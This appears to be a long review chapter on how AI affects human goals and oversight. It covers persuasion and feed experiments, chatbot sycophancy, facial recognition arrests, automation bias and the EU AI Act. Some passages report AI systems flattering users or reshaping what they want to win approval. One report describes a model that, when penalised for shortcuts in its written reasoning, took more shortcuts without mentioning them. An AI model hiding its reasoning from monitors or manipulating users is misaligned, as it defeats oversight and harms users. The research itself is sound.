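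Case reports like these can show that something happens and, where a transcript survives, how it happened. For example, a transcript can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion and the user then expanded it. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in conversations about surveillance plots and divine missions, which makes it less likely that journalists just picked out a few very unusual cases.

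But case reports cannot show how common such delusions are, because nobody reports the millions of uneventful conversations. They also cannot show that the chatbot caused the illness. The illness may instead lead to the heavy use, because a person who is becoming delusional may seek out a listener that is available all night and never objects. Twelve weeks of use before a breakdown fits either explanation. The 0.048% figure for distorted beliefs is not a rate of psychosis either, because it includes ordinary false beliefs and is based on transcripts rather than diagnoses. To estimate how much chatbots add to the risk, researchers would have to follow comparable people with different levels of use over time.

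### Experiments on feeds and political persuasion

Experiments can establish cause more firmly, and the strongest ones concern political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of the social network X to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed reorders those posts and adds posts from other accounts. Of those assigned, 4,965 completed the final survey.

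About 1,200 of these participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Compared with those who stayed on it, the ones who switched to the algorithm moved in a conservative direction:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
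- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

The shift on a combined index of political attitudes was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Participants did not change which party they identified with or become more hostile to the other side. The change in priorities is the result most relevant to goals, because it concerns what people want a government to work on.

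Switching off the algorithmic feed made no significant difference to the attitudes of the roughly 3,760 participants who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who later turn it off keep following the accounts they found through it, so they still see much of the same material.

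This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence that the effect persists comes from comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had stayed with the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but acknowledge that the groups may also differ in ways they could not measure, such as a desire for control.

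It is also unclear whether these users were misled or persuaded. A conservative activist may make a good argument, and some participants may have learned something true. But the posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, and popularity is a poor guide to whether a post is right or important. The algorithmic feed therefore does badly on the test of whether an influence responds to the facts.

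Chatbots can argue with people one at a time, which seems to make them more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with an AI model arguing for an assigned position. A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views by 2.94 percentage points more than a written message from the same model, or 41% more. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that a conversation shifted people's views by about ten points in total. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

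Survey answers may not predict what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore measured political behaviour as well as attitudes, with petitions among its topics, and found that AI persuasion had sizable effects on behaviour too.

Comparing AI fairly with human persuaders is difficult. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared conversations with four AI models to a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a human advocate argued for immigration. Any difference could come from the length or format as much as from the persuader. A comparison is fairer when both sides argue in writing, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was also more persuasive under that condition.

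In the British experiments, the researchers chose the AI's position before the conversation, so the AI would have argued just as hard for the other side. A lawyer would do the same, and courts deal with this by hearing both sides. The danger is therefore greatest when people hear only one persuasive source and have no reason to look for another. An experiment that assigns people to a conversation cannot measure how often this happens in ordinary life.

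### Is it enough for AI to do what people want?

Many researchers hope to make AI safe by making it "intent-aligned", so that it does what people want. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this is not enough, because an AI system can also change what people want. They use "agency" to mean having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them.

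Mitelut and colleagues' first premise is that upbringing, culture and politics shape what people want, and that AI now does too. This is hard to dispute, and the experiment on X is direct evidence for it. Work on alignment, by contrast, often treats a person's intent as a fixed starting point that the AI must discover.

They then argue that people are bad at noticing when they lose control of their own goals. According to one theory in neuroscience, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares it with what happens, and a match produces the feeling of being in control. The comparison doesn't depend on where the goal came from, so a manipulated person can feel fully in charge. The premise is plausible, but much of the evidence concerns movements lasting about a second, and it may not apply to choices people think about for months. The users who regretted sending AI-written messages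 did notice that something was wrong.

A system that aims for people's approval can get it by solving their problems or by making the people themselves simpler and easier to please. Mitelut and colleagues think the second is easier, so capable systems will tend to learn it even if nobody intends this and the systems do not seek power. This is the most disputed premise in their argument. One can object that it depends on the training, since a system judged by the goals a person had at the outset would not be rated any better for changing them.

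Mitelut and colleagues support their argument with simulations. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally good in the long run. When only random events affect how much she values each option, her choices stay varied. The researchers then add an AI system that recommends the option it estimates she values most, and each recommendation slightly raises the value of that option. The push is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but she eventually chooses one option almost every time, because small pushes in the same direction add up while random changes tend to cancel out. The effect is weaker, but still present, if the AI uses only her original values.

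The simulation shows that honest recommendations can narrow a person's choices if they also affect what she values. It does not show that an AI system would learn to simplify what people want, because the researchers built that effect into the model. She may not be worse off, since she ends up with more reward than she did without the AI. Someone who tries four hobbies and settles happily on one has also narrowed her choices. The loss matters more if her circumstances change and she can no longer imagine wanting anything else.

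They propose giving AI systems a separate aim of preserving agency. The system would add up the value of all the goals open to a person after an action, multiplying the value of any goal that had declined by a penalty factor. It would then choose the action with the best combination of expected approval and preserved agency. This formula still lets a large gain in one goal justify the complete loss of another, which the penalty is meant to prevent. Suppose a person has two goals worth 10 each, and an action raises one to 30 and destroys the other. The penalty factor multiplies the new value of the lost goal, which is zero, so the total rises from 20 to 30 whatever the factor is. A penalty on the amount lost would work better.

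There are also practical objections, several of which Mitelut and colleagues raise themselves. One is that no system could calculate how an action will change the future choices of everyone it affects. They accept this and suggest starting with a list of basic protections, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Another is that people have always given up some freedom for safety and comfort. They ask in reply who would have the authority to make that trade for everyone, and whether it could ever be safe to hand nearly all agency to AI.

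Another problem is that the paper proposes that AI systems increasingly replace people in judging what preserves agency, on the grounds that people will not understand the effects of very advanced systems. This would give AI more influence over which goals count as worth preserving, which was the original worry. The argument is most convincing as a warning that people's approval is weak evidence of safety when the AI has helped to shape it. The high ratings that Claude users gave to conversations with signs of false belief also support this warning.

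### AI in corporate strategy and decisions about war

Organisations can also adopt goals they would not endorse on reflection. Chin and colleagues worry about companies that let AI systems write their strategy. They argue that such systems usually aim for things that are easy to measure over a short period, such as revenue growth, lower costs and market share. The system may leave out a company's deeper purpose because it is harder to express as a number.

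Suppose a delivery company that exists to serve remote towns asks an AI system for a five-year plan. The system recommends closing the least profitable depot, and the next year it recommends closing another. Each closure makes financial sense. After five years the company no longer serves the towns, although nobody decided to abandon that purpose.

Human managers and consultants also pursue what they can measure, as the fake accounts at Wells Fargo showed. Chin and colleagues do not compare strategies written by AI with those written by people, so it is unknown whether AI makes this tendency worse. AI could even help if someone asked it to check a plan for conflicts with the company's purpose. The risk is greater if many firms take similar advice from the same few models, because those firms may then all neglect the same things.

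Mistakes in strategy are also hard to catch, because strategic goals can take years to play out. By then, a recession or a new competitor may explain the result, and no one can observe how the company would have done had it chosen differently. Chin and colleagues add that organisations set strategic goals less often than operational ones, which leaves less data for training an AI system to set them well. Managers therefore get little feedback to teach them when to distrust an AI system's advice, and automation bias can make them accept it anyway.

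Decisions about war raise the same problem with much higher stakes. Chin and colleagues cite Erskine and Miller (2025), who argue that existing AI-driven systems could influence whether and when states go to war. Once a government has chosen war, it sets many further goals to support that choice, and reversing course becomes very difficult. The government may also never learn whether the advice was right. If an AI system predicts an invasion and the government strikes first, nobody will find out whether the enemy would have attacked.

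AI could contribute to a war without recommending one. Chin and colleagues imagine a government that uses an AI system to watch a tense border but finds that it makes too many errors. The government feels it has lost control, so it sends a battle-ready force to guard the border while the system is repaired. The neighbouring state takes this for aggression, and fighting begins. The fault was small and repairable, but the government went from watching the border, a modest goal, to guarding it by force, which threatened its more important goal of staying at peace. A broken radar could have started the same chain of events, but AI adds to the danger if governments come to rely on AI systems more widely without knowing how often they are wrong.

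### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The best-tested remedies are changes to social media feeds. On X, switching off the algorithm did not reverse its apparent effects within seven weeks. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election also found that a chronological feed did not change users' political attitudes. Leaving a platform may do more. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised, though a similar one in 2020 had a less certain effect on voting. If the algorithm works mainly by changing which accounts people follow, a chronological feed would help most as the default for new users who have not yet followed anyone, but none of these experiments included such users.

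Some researchers propose keeping the algorithm but having it rank a post higher when people who usually disagree both approve of it. The closest test that Gauthier and colleagues describe used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents up or down X's feed. This changed how participants felt about the other side, which shows that ranking can affect hostility, but the experiment did not test the effect of promoting posts that both sides approve of. A feed that favours agreement could also bury a correct minority view, which would be another way of shifting people's goals without giving them reasons.

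For chatbots, the main proposal is to make models less sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested a "preference model", which scores possible answers during training so that the chatbot can learn to give better ones. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the model favoured. Anthropic had trained this model to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, but choosing answers by its scores did not much change how common disempowering ones were. Ordinary training of this kind may not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on how users fare in the long run instead of how satisfied they are at the time, and having the AI check in with users periodically. They did not test whether either would help people keep to their own values.

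A less sycophantic model could also be bad for business, since users seem to like the conversations that put them at risk. A model that always refused to give an opinion would be little use to someone who needs to hear that her partner's behaviour is dangerous. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come before autonomy when a user is in acute crisis.

Chin and colleagues also suggest that people write down their goals before using AI heavily, then regularly set aside time without AI to compare their current goals with the written ones. This takes little effort and gives people a record of their goals that the AI has not influenced. But it is only a proposal so far, and the people who most need it may be the least able to do it alone. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that children and people with severe psychological difficulties may need outside help.

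They also propose public education modelled on Australia's SunSmart campaign, which began in the 1980s and taught people to protect themselves from the sun. They call SunSmart extremely successful, but its success is weak evidence that a similar campaign about AI would work. Sunburn hurts within hours, whereas people whose beliefs a chatbot has distorted often feel that the conversation went well. A campaign would have to teach them to distrust an experience they enjoyed. It could more easily teach specific habits, such as asking a chatbot to argue the opposite case before acting on its advice.

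For organisations, Chin and colleagues recommend letting AI help set operational goals, which people can check quickly, but limiting it to an advisory role in strategy. There it would supply analysis, and people would propose and choose the goals. This recommendation is also untested. Analysis can still steer a decision, because a report that covers only the profit on each route will make closing the remote depots look sensible. The company would do better to state its purpose first and require every plan to include an explanation of how it serves that purpose. An advisory role also addresses only part of the worry about war. Erskine and Miller are concerned with AI systems that influence leaders' decisions, and a system can do that without authority to decide.

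## Human judgement and oversight when AI informs decisions

When an AI system only gives advice, a person still makes the decision, and many organisations rely on that person to catch the system's mistakes. This is one form of human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can review, change or stop what an AI system does. Oversight can fail at any step of the control loop. If the AI gives people a distorted picture of the situation, they can reason well and still decide badly. Even with an accurate picture, they may have too little time to act on it, or they may accept the AI's recommendation without investigating further.

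### Wrongful arrests and simulated voters

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away where he had never been. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that face recognition software had matched a police photograph of him with footage of the burglar. Choudhury has a beard, and he thought the man in the footage looked about ten years younger. Police held him for nearly ten hours, although he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime.

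British police are supposed to treat a match as intelligence, not fact. Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, said an officer had compared the two faces before deciding on the arrest. But this check was not independent of the software, which searches about 19 million police photographs for people who resemble the suspect. The innocent people it returns are therefore the ones an officer is most likely to confuse with him.

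The error rate also depends on the suspect's race. Research for the British government found that, at certain settings, the software produced false matches for 5.5% of Black faces, 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white faces. The rate for Asian faces was 100 times the rate for white faces. An officer who had learned how much to trust the software by searching for white suspects would trust it far too much when the suspect was Asian.

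Police had Choudhury's photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. The second arrest added another photograph, which could produce more false matches. Thames Valley Police admitted to him that bias in the software might have contributed to the second arrest, but an officer wrote that there was no need to raise the matter for "wider organisational learning". A control loop can correct its errors only if someone feeds them back into it. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had also complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and had successfully lobbied to use the biased one.

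The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States that resulted from police relying on face recognition. Like the case reports of delusions linked to chatbots, this count can't show how common the failure is. Researchers would also need to know how many searches led to arrests and how many of those arrests were right.

Governments, parties and companies use opinion polls to learn what people think, but polling is getting harder. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, estimate that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Some firms therefore have AI models answer as imaginary members of the public, a method called silicon sampling. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The finding came from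 simulated respondents created by the start-up Aaru, and according to the New Statesman (2026), Axios did not say so at first. Weatherby and Recht (2026), in *It's Called Silicon Sampling, and It's Going to Ruin Public Opinion Polling*, use the case to warn against silicon sampling.

The tests so far support them. FlowingData (2025) describes a comparison by Morris and the survey firm Verasight in which AI models missed the real figures for Donald Trump's approval and for voting intentions by 4 to 23 percentage points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and it reached 15 for some groups, including Black respondents. The models almost never answered "don't know", though about 3% of people did. Morris and colleagues later ran four experiments based on popular industry methods, and simulated respondents could not replace people in any of them. Verasight has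 a commercial interest in surveys of real people, but Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, also found weak results for subgroups when they compared 18 models with a large academic survey. The models' answers also varied greatly with the wording of the prompt.

The greater danger is that a simulated poll can miss a change in opinion. A model's answers reflect what people wrote and said before its training ended, unless someone supplies newer data. If a scandal turns voters against a policy next month, the simulated poll may still show support for it, and a government that relies on the poll won't know it has a reason to reconsider.

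Developers also observe AI models by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that the model's mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

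### When there is no time to correct

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in an event now called the Flash Crash. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the two US regulators that investigated it, an investment fund started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the American stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its rate of selling at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price.

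Much of the trading volume that afternoon came from automated traders passing the same contracts back and forth, so the high volume did not mean, as it often does, that there were plenty of buyers. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The rising volume made the fund's program sell faster, which pushed prices down further. The contracts' price stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

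People have disputed how much the fund was to blame, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the same market that day. But nobody could have understood the situation and stepped in within 14 seconds. The pause worked because people had designed it in advance and given it a clear trigger. As Chin and colleagues note, the programs involved were ordinary algorithms, not AI. AI systems can make a wider range of decisions at such speeds, and a trigger is harder to define for many of those decisions than for a falling price.

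A slower system does not necessarily give people enough time either, because it is hard to stay alert for hours while supervising a machine that rarely needs help. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. An attentive driver could have braked in that time, but the person Uber employed to watch the road was looking at her phone.

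Competition can also reduce the time available for review. Chin and colleagues describe a loop in which algorithms speed up decisions and writing, and others adopt more algorithms because they have to keep pace. They mention an American general, William Taylor, who said he consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions because it helped him decide "at the right time". An army that waits for a careful review may lose to one that doesn't, so a commander cannot easily choose to slow down.

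### Automation bias and justified trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead people to do something wrong because the machine recommended it, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Nobody checks everything, though, and accepting a result unchecked is not always automation bias, as when a shopkeeper accepts her calculator's total.

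Trust in a system is justified when a person has good grounds to think it is reliable in the kind of case at hand, and would rely on it less if it were unreliable. Suppose a radiologist accepts an AI tool's reading of ordinary scans but checks it closely for patients with metal implants, where she knows it performs badly. If the tool makes a rare mistake on an ordinary scan and she misses it, she was unlucky. She would show automation bias if she trusted it equally on both kinds of scan. We therefore can't tell from a single mistake whether someone trusted a machine too much.

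People struggle to trust AI systems to the right degree because the systems give few signs of failure. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) compares them with an MRI scanner. Radiologists learn what makes the scanner's images inaccurate, so they pause the scan if a patient fails to hold her breath. But a wrong answer from an AI system often looks like a right one, and the system may attach a high confidence score to both. Users then have little besides the system's overall record to judge an answer by, so they rely on the system too much in some cases and too little in others.

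### Experiments on deference

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

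In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone, and receiving more wrong answers did not significantly lower it.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

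| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: everyone with access | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| 2: frequent users, no time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| 2: frequent users, 30 seconds | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| 3: frequent users, no reward or feedback | 42% | 77% | 27% |
| 3: frequent users, reward and feedback | 64% | 85% | 41% |

Frequent users are those who consulted the chatbot at least twice. In the second and third experiments, the figures without AI come from one puzzle that all participants answered without it. Rewards and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers from 20% to 42%, but people still accepted most of them. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes.

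Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people stop reasoning and adopt the AI's answer as their own. They present it as a broader disposition than automation bias. But they count every wrong answer that a participant took from the chatbot as surrender, even if the participant had thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

It is also unclear how unreasonable the participants were. They had no reason to expect a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, and each of them saw only a few of its answers, so even those who received feedback had little chance to learn how unreliable it was. If its right and wrong answers were equally common, people with access to it in the first experiment solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those who worked alone, so even this very unreliable chatbot helped slightly on average. Results from puzzles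 with little at stake are also only indirect evidence of how a manager would treat an AI's advice about dismissing someone, although Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the findings have significant implications for anyone who manages people.

Trials suggest that doctors with more expertise defer less to AI, but still defer to some extent. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a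 20-hour course on AI. Even after the course, doctors whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those whose advice had no inserted errors.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more often than the same advice from a human expert. This is compatible with the results with doctors, because the radiologists might also have followed a mistaken colleague. The Dutch civil servants may have been unusually wary, since the study took place soon after a scandal in which the authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud.

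In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave a military task to 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat reluctant to follow its advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. Soldiers have training and a chain of command, so they may behave differently.

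### What a reviewer needs

In a hypothetical case, an AI system processes 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer signs off all of them but has time to look closely at only 200, which she picks at random. Those contain about 10 of the errors, and she catches 80% of them. She therefore corrects about 8 errors and signs off the other 42 or so, and the organisation can still truthfully report that a person approved every decision.

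She could also make things worse. If she wrongly overturned 5% of the 190 correct decisions she examined, she would add 9 or 10 errors, more than the 8 she removed. This is a realistic risk. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

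For her review to be useful, she needs information that the AI's answer does not already contain, such as the original application. She also needs the competence and time to judge it, and the authority to overrule the system without asking permission. Even then, she needs a reason to disagree. If her employer counts how many applications she clears in a day, and questions her only when she departs from the AI's recommendation, agreeing is always safer for her.

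Most of these were missing at Starbucks Korea. On 18 May 2026, the company launched a "Tank Day" promotion for its "SS Tank" tumblers. The date is the anniversary of the 1980 pro-democracy uprising in Gwangju, which the military crushed (Fortune, 2026). The crackdown killed 165 civilians, according to official figures. The promotion also evoked the death under torture of the student activist Park Jong-chul (The Korea Times, *Starbucks HQ apologizes over 'Tank Day' controversy*, 2026). Its slogan, "Thwack it on the table", recalled the police's claim in 1987 that he had died after an investigator struck a desk. The promotion caused a public outcry, sales fell sharply and the head of Starbucks Korea lost his job.

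The company's investigation found that seven officials approved the campaign, some without opening the design file (Malay Mail, 2026). It also found that the company had put speed first and skipped the review its legal team used to carry out, and that nobody objected. According to reports cited by Chin and colleagues, someone added the slogan later and never submitted it for approval, so even a careful official might not have seen it.

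Seven approvals give strong protection only if the officials review what they sign and judge it independently. If each had an even chance of noticing the problem, independently of the others, all seven would miss it only once in 128 times. But an official who signs routinely without checking has no chance of noticing, and each signature can make the next person feel that someone has already checked. Afterwards the company arranged for history and sociology professors to train its staff, and planned to close its stores early so that employees could watch a recording. This training may make staff more competent, but it will not help if an official never opens the file.

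It is less clear how much AI contributed. The employees told investigators they had asked an AI system for suggestions, but Malay Mail reports that it was unclear whether they had used any. Chin and colleagues cite a report that an AI tool produced the slogan when asked for a phrase to rhyme with an existing one. They argue that AI systems often lack the unspoken knowledge people pick up from living in a society. That may be true, but the employees lived in South Korea and said they had never thought of the anniversary either. The case is therefore much better evidence about routine approval than about AI.

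### Tracking and tracing

If a signature doesn't prove that a person is in control, we need another test. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which was partly a response to the debate on autonomous weapons.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A weapon that continues its attack after soldiers surrender fails this condition because it does not respond to a reason to stop. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. This person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must understand that others may rightly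 hold them responsible for those effects.

These conditions can be met without a person approving each action. A car that brakes for pedestrians on its own may meet both if its designers understand how it behaves and accept responsibility for it. Having a person press "approve" on every recommendation may not satisfy either condition. The chairman of the group that runs Starbucks Korea took full responsibility for the campaign, but an apology after the event doesn't satisfy the tracing condition by itself, because the condition requires that someone was in a position to understand what the approval process could let through.

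The tracking condition is hard to apply where people's reasons conflict. A police force may want to identify more suspects, while the public wants fewer wrongful arrests, and face recognition software cannot respond fully to both. Someone has to decide whose reasons count before anyone can test whether the system tracks them. The tracing condition is easier to check, but an organisation could formally satisfy it by naming a responsible person and giving her a short course.

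### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. He cites evidence that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, because they defer to algorithms or override them in the wrong cases. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they let an agency justify using a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, while the officials who bought the algorithm and the company that built it escape scrutiny.

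The Choudhury case fits this pattern. Thames Valley Police defended the arrest by saying it rested on an officer's visual assessment. The officer's check drew attention away from the decision to keep using software that was much more likely to produce a false match for an Asian man.

Green would replace rules about individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine and approve the case before the agency could use the algorithm. In the illustrative example, the agency would have to disclose that its reviewer catches 8 errors in 50.

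One reply is that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several in *Humans in the Loop*, such as treating people with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. A woman who loses her benefits may want to explain her situation to someone who can listen, even if that person is no more accurate than the algorithm. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not answer Green's charge about legitimacy. An agency that employs a reviewer to treat people with dignity should not present that reviewer as a safeguard against errors.

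Poor oversight is still better than none if everything else stays the same, since 42 errors are fewer than 50. But Green argues that without the promise of oversight, the agency might never have adopted the algorithm. His review of policies cannot show how often this happens. His remedy also relies on people, since officials and citizens would review an algorithm before its adoption. Their approval can become as routine as that of the seven at Starbucks Korea, though they would at least have more time and would be judging a system's overall record instead of one case.

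### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, policing and medicine. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
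- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate, although their mistakes can lead to wrongful detention.

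These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

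Article 14 covers most of what a reviewer needs, and it is one of the few legal provisions that mention automation bias by name. But it mainly requires that people *can* oversee a system. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch, or require the kind of evidence Green wants before anyone relies on their oversight. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, as the doctors in Pakistan showed. The Act doesn't say how much time a reviewer must have, so the reviewer in the illustrative example might meet many of its requirements and still let 42 errors through.

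### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A simple way to make people think for themselves is to have them decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 participants who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some made a choice first and could then revise it. Others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or click to see it. People were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They still followed some wrong suggestions, and they liked the most effective designs least. The designs worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who probably needed them less.

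The same remedy, deciding before seeing the AI's advice, had a drawback when professionals used it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded their own view first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. People may become attached to an answer after committing to it. Deciding first is therefore most useful where the person is about as good as the AI and tends to make different mistakes. If the AI is much better, deciding first could lead people to reject good advice.

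Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Buijsman and colleagues instead propose warnings about the risk of failure, which would tell users when a case differs from those the system handles well. If such warnings worked, they would help a reviewer use her time better. In the illustrative example, if the fifth of cases she examined contained half of the errors instead of a fifth of them, she would catch 20 errors without working any longer. However, AI systems are poor at recognising their own errors, and a reviewer who learns to rely on warnings may stop checking the cases without one.

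Feedback and rewards have better support. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rejected wrong answers twice as often when they were given both, though the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. It also used puzzles with known answers, whereas a judge who grants parole or a manager who rejects an applicant may wait years to learn whether the decision was right, or never find out.

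Organisations can create some of this feedback themselves by inserting cases with known errors. Airports, for example, project images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of luggage to keep security staff alert and measure how many they find. An agency could measure how many inserted errors its reviewers catch, and give them fewer cases or withdraw the AI if they catch too few. Such tests cover only the kinds of error that someone has thought to insert. The organisation would also have to treat reviewers' objections as useful work, even when they delay a launch.

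Chin and colleagues argue that organisations should decide where to use AI before considering any of these measures, because in some settings the risk is too great and the technology too unreliable. If an organisation does go ahead, they recommend a reviewer who knows the subject, is trained in how oversight fails and has support in the role. Reviewers may need to keep doing some of the work without AI to maintain their expertise.

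## Lost skills and too much AI output to handle

If people stop doing a job because an AI tool does it for them, they may be unable to take over when the tool fails, or even to notice the failure. Even if people keep their skills, AI can give them more to deal with than they can manage, as when a small team has to read thousands of AI-written applications. Under Ashby's law, control depends on whether people's range of responses matches the range of disturbances they face, so they can lose control if they have fewer responses or face more kinds of disturbance.

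### Ability and how much of it people use

How well people work without AI depends on their skills and on how fully they use them. Suppose a doctor examines patients' bowels with software that draws a box around possible growths. One day the software is off, and she misses a growth she would once have found. She may have lost the skill to spot it, or she may have got used to waiting for the box and searched less carefully. A reminder might be enough to make her search carefully again, but if she has lost the skill, she will need retraining.

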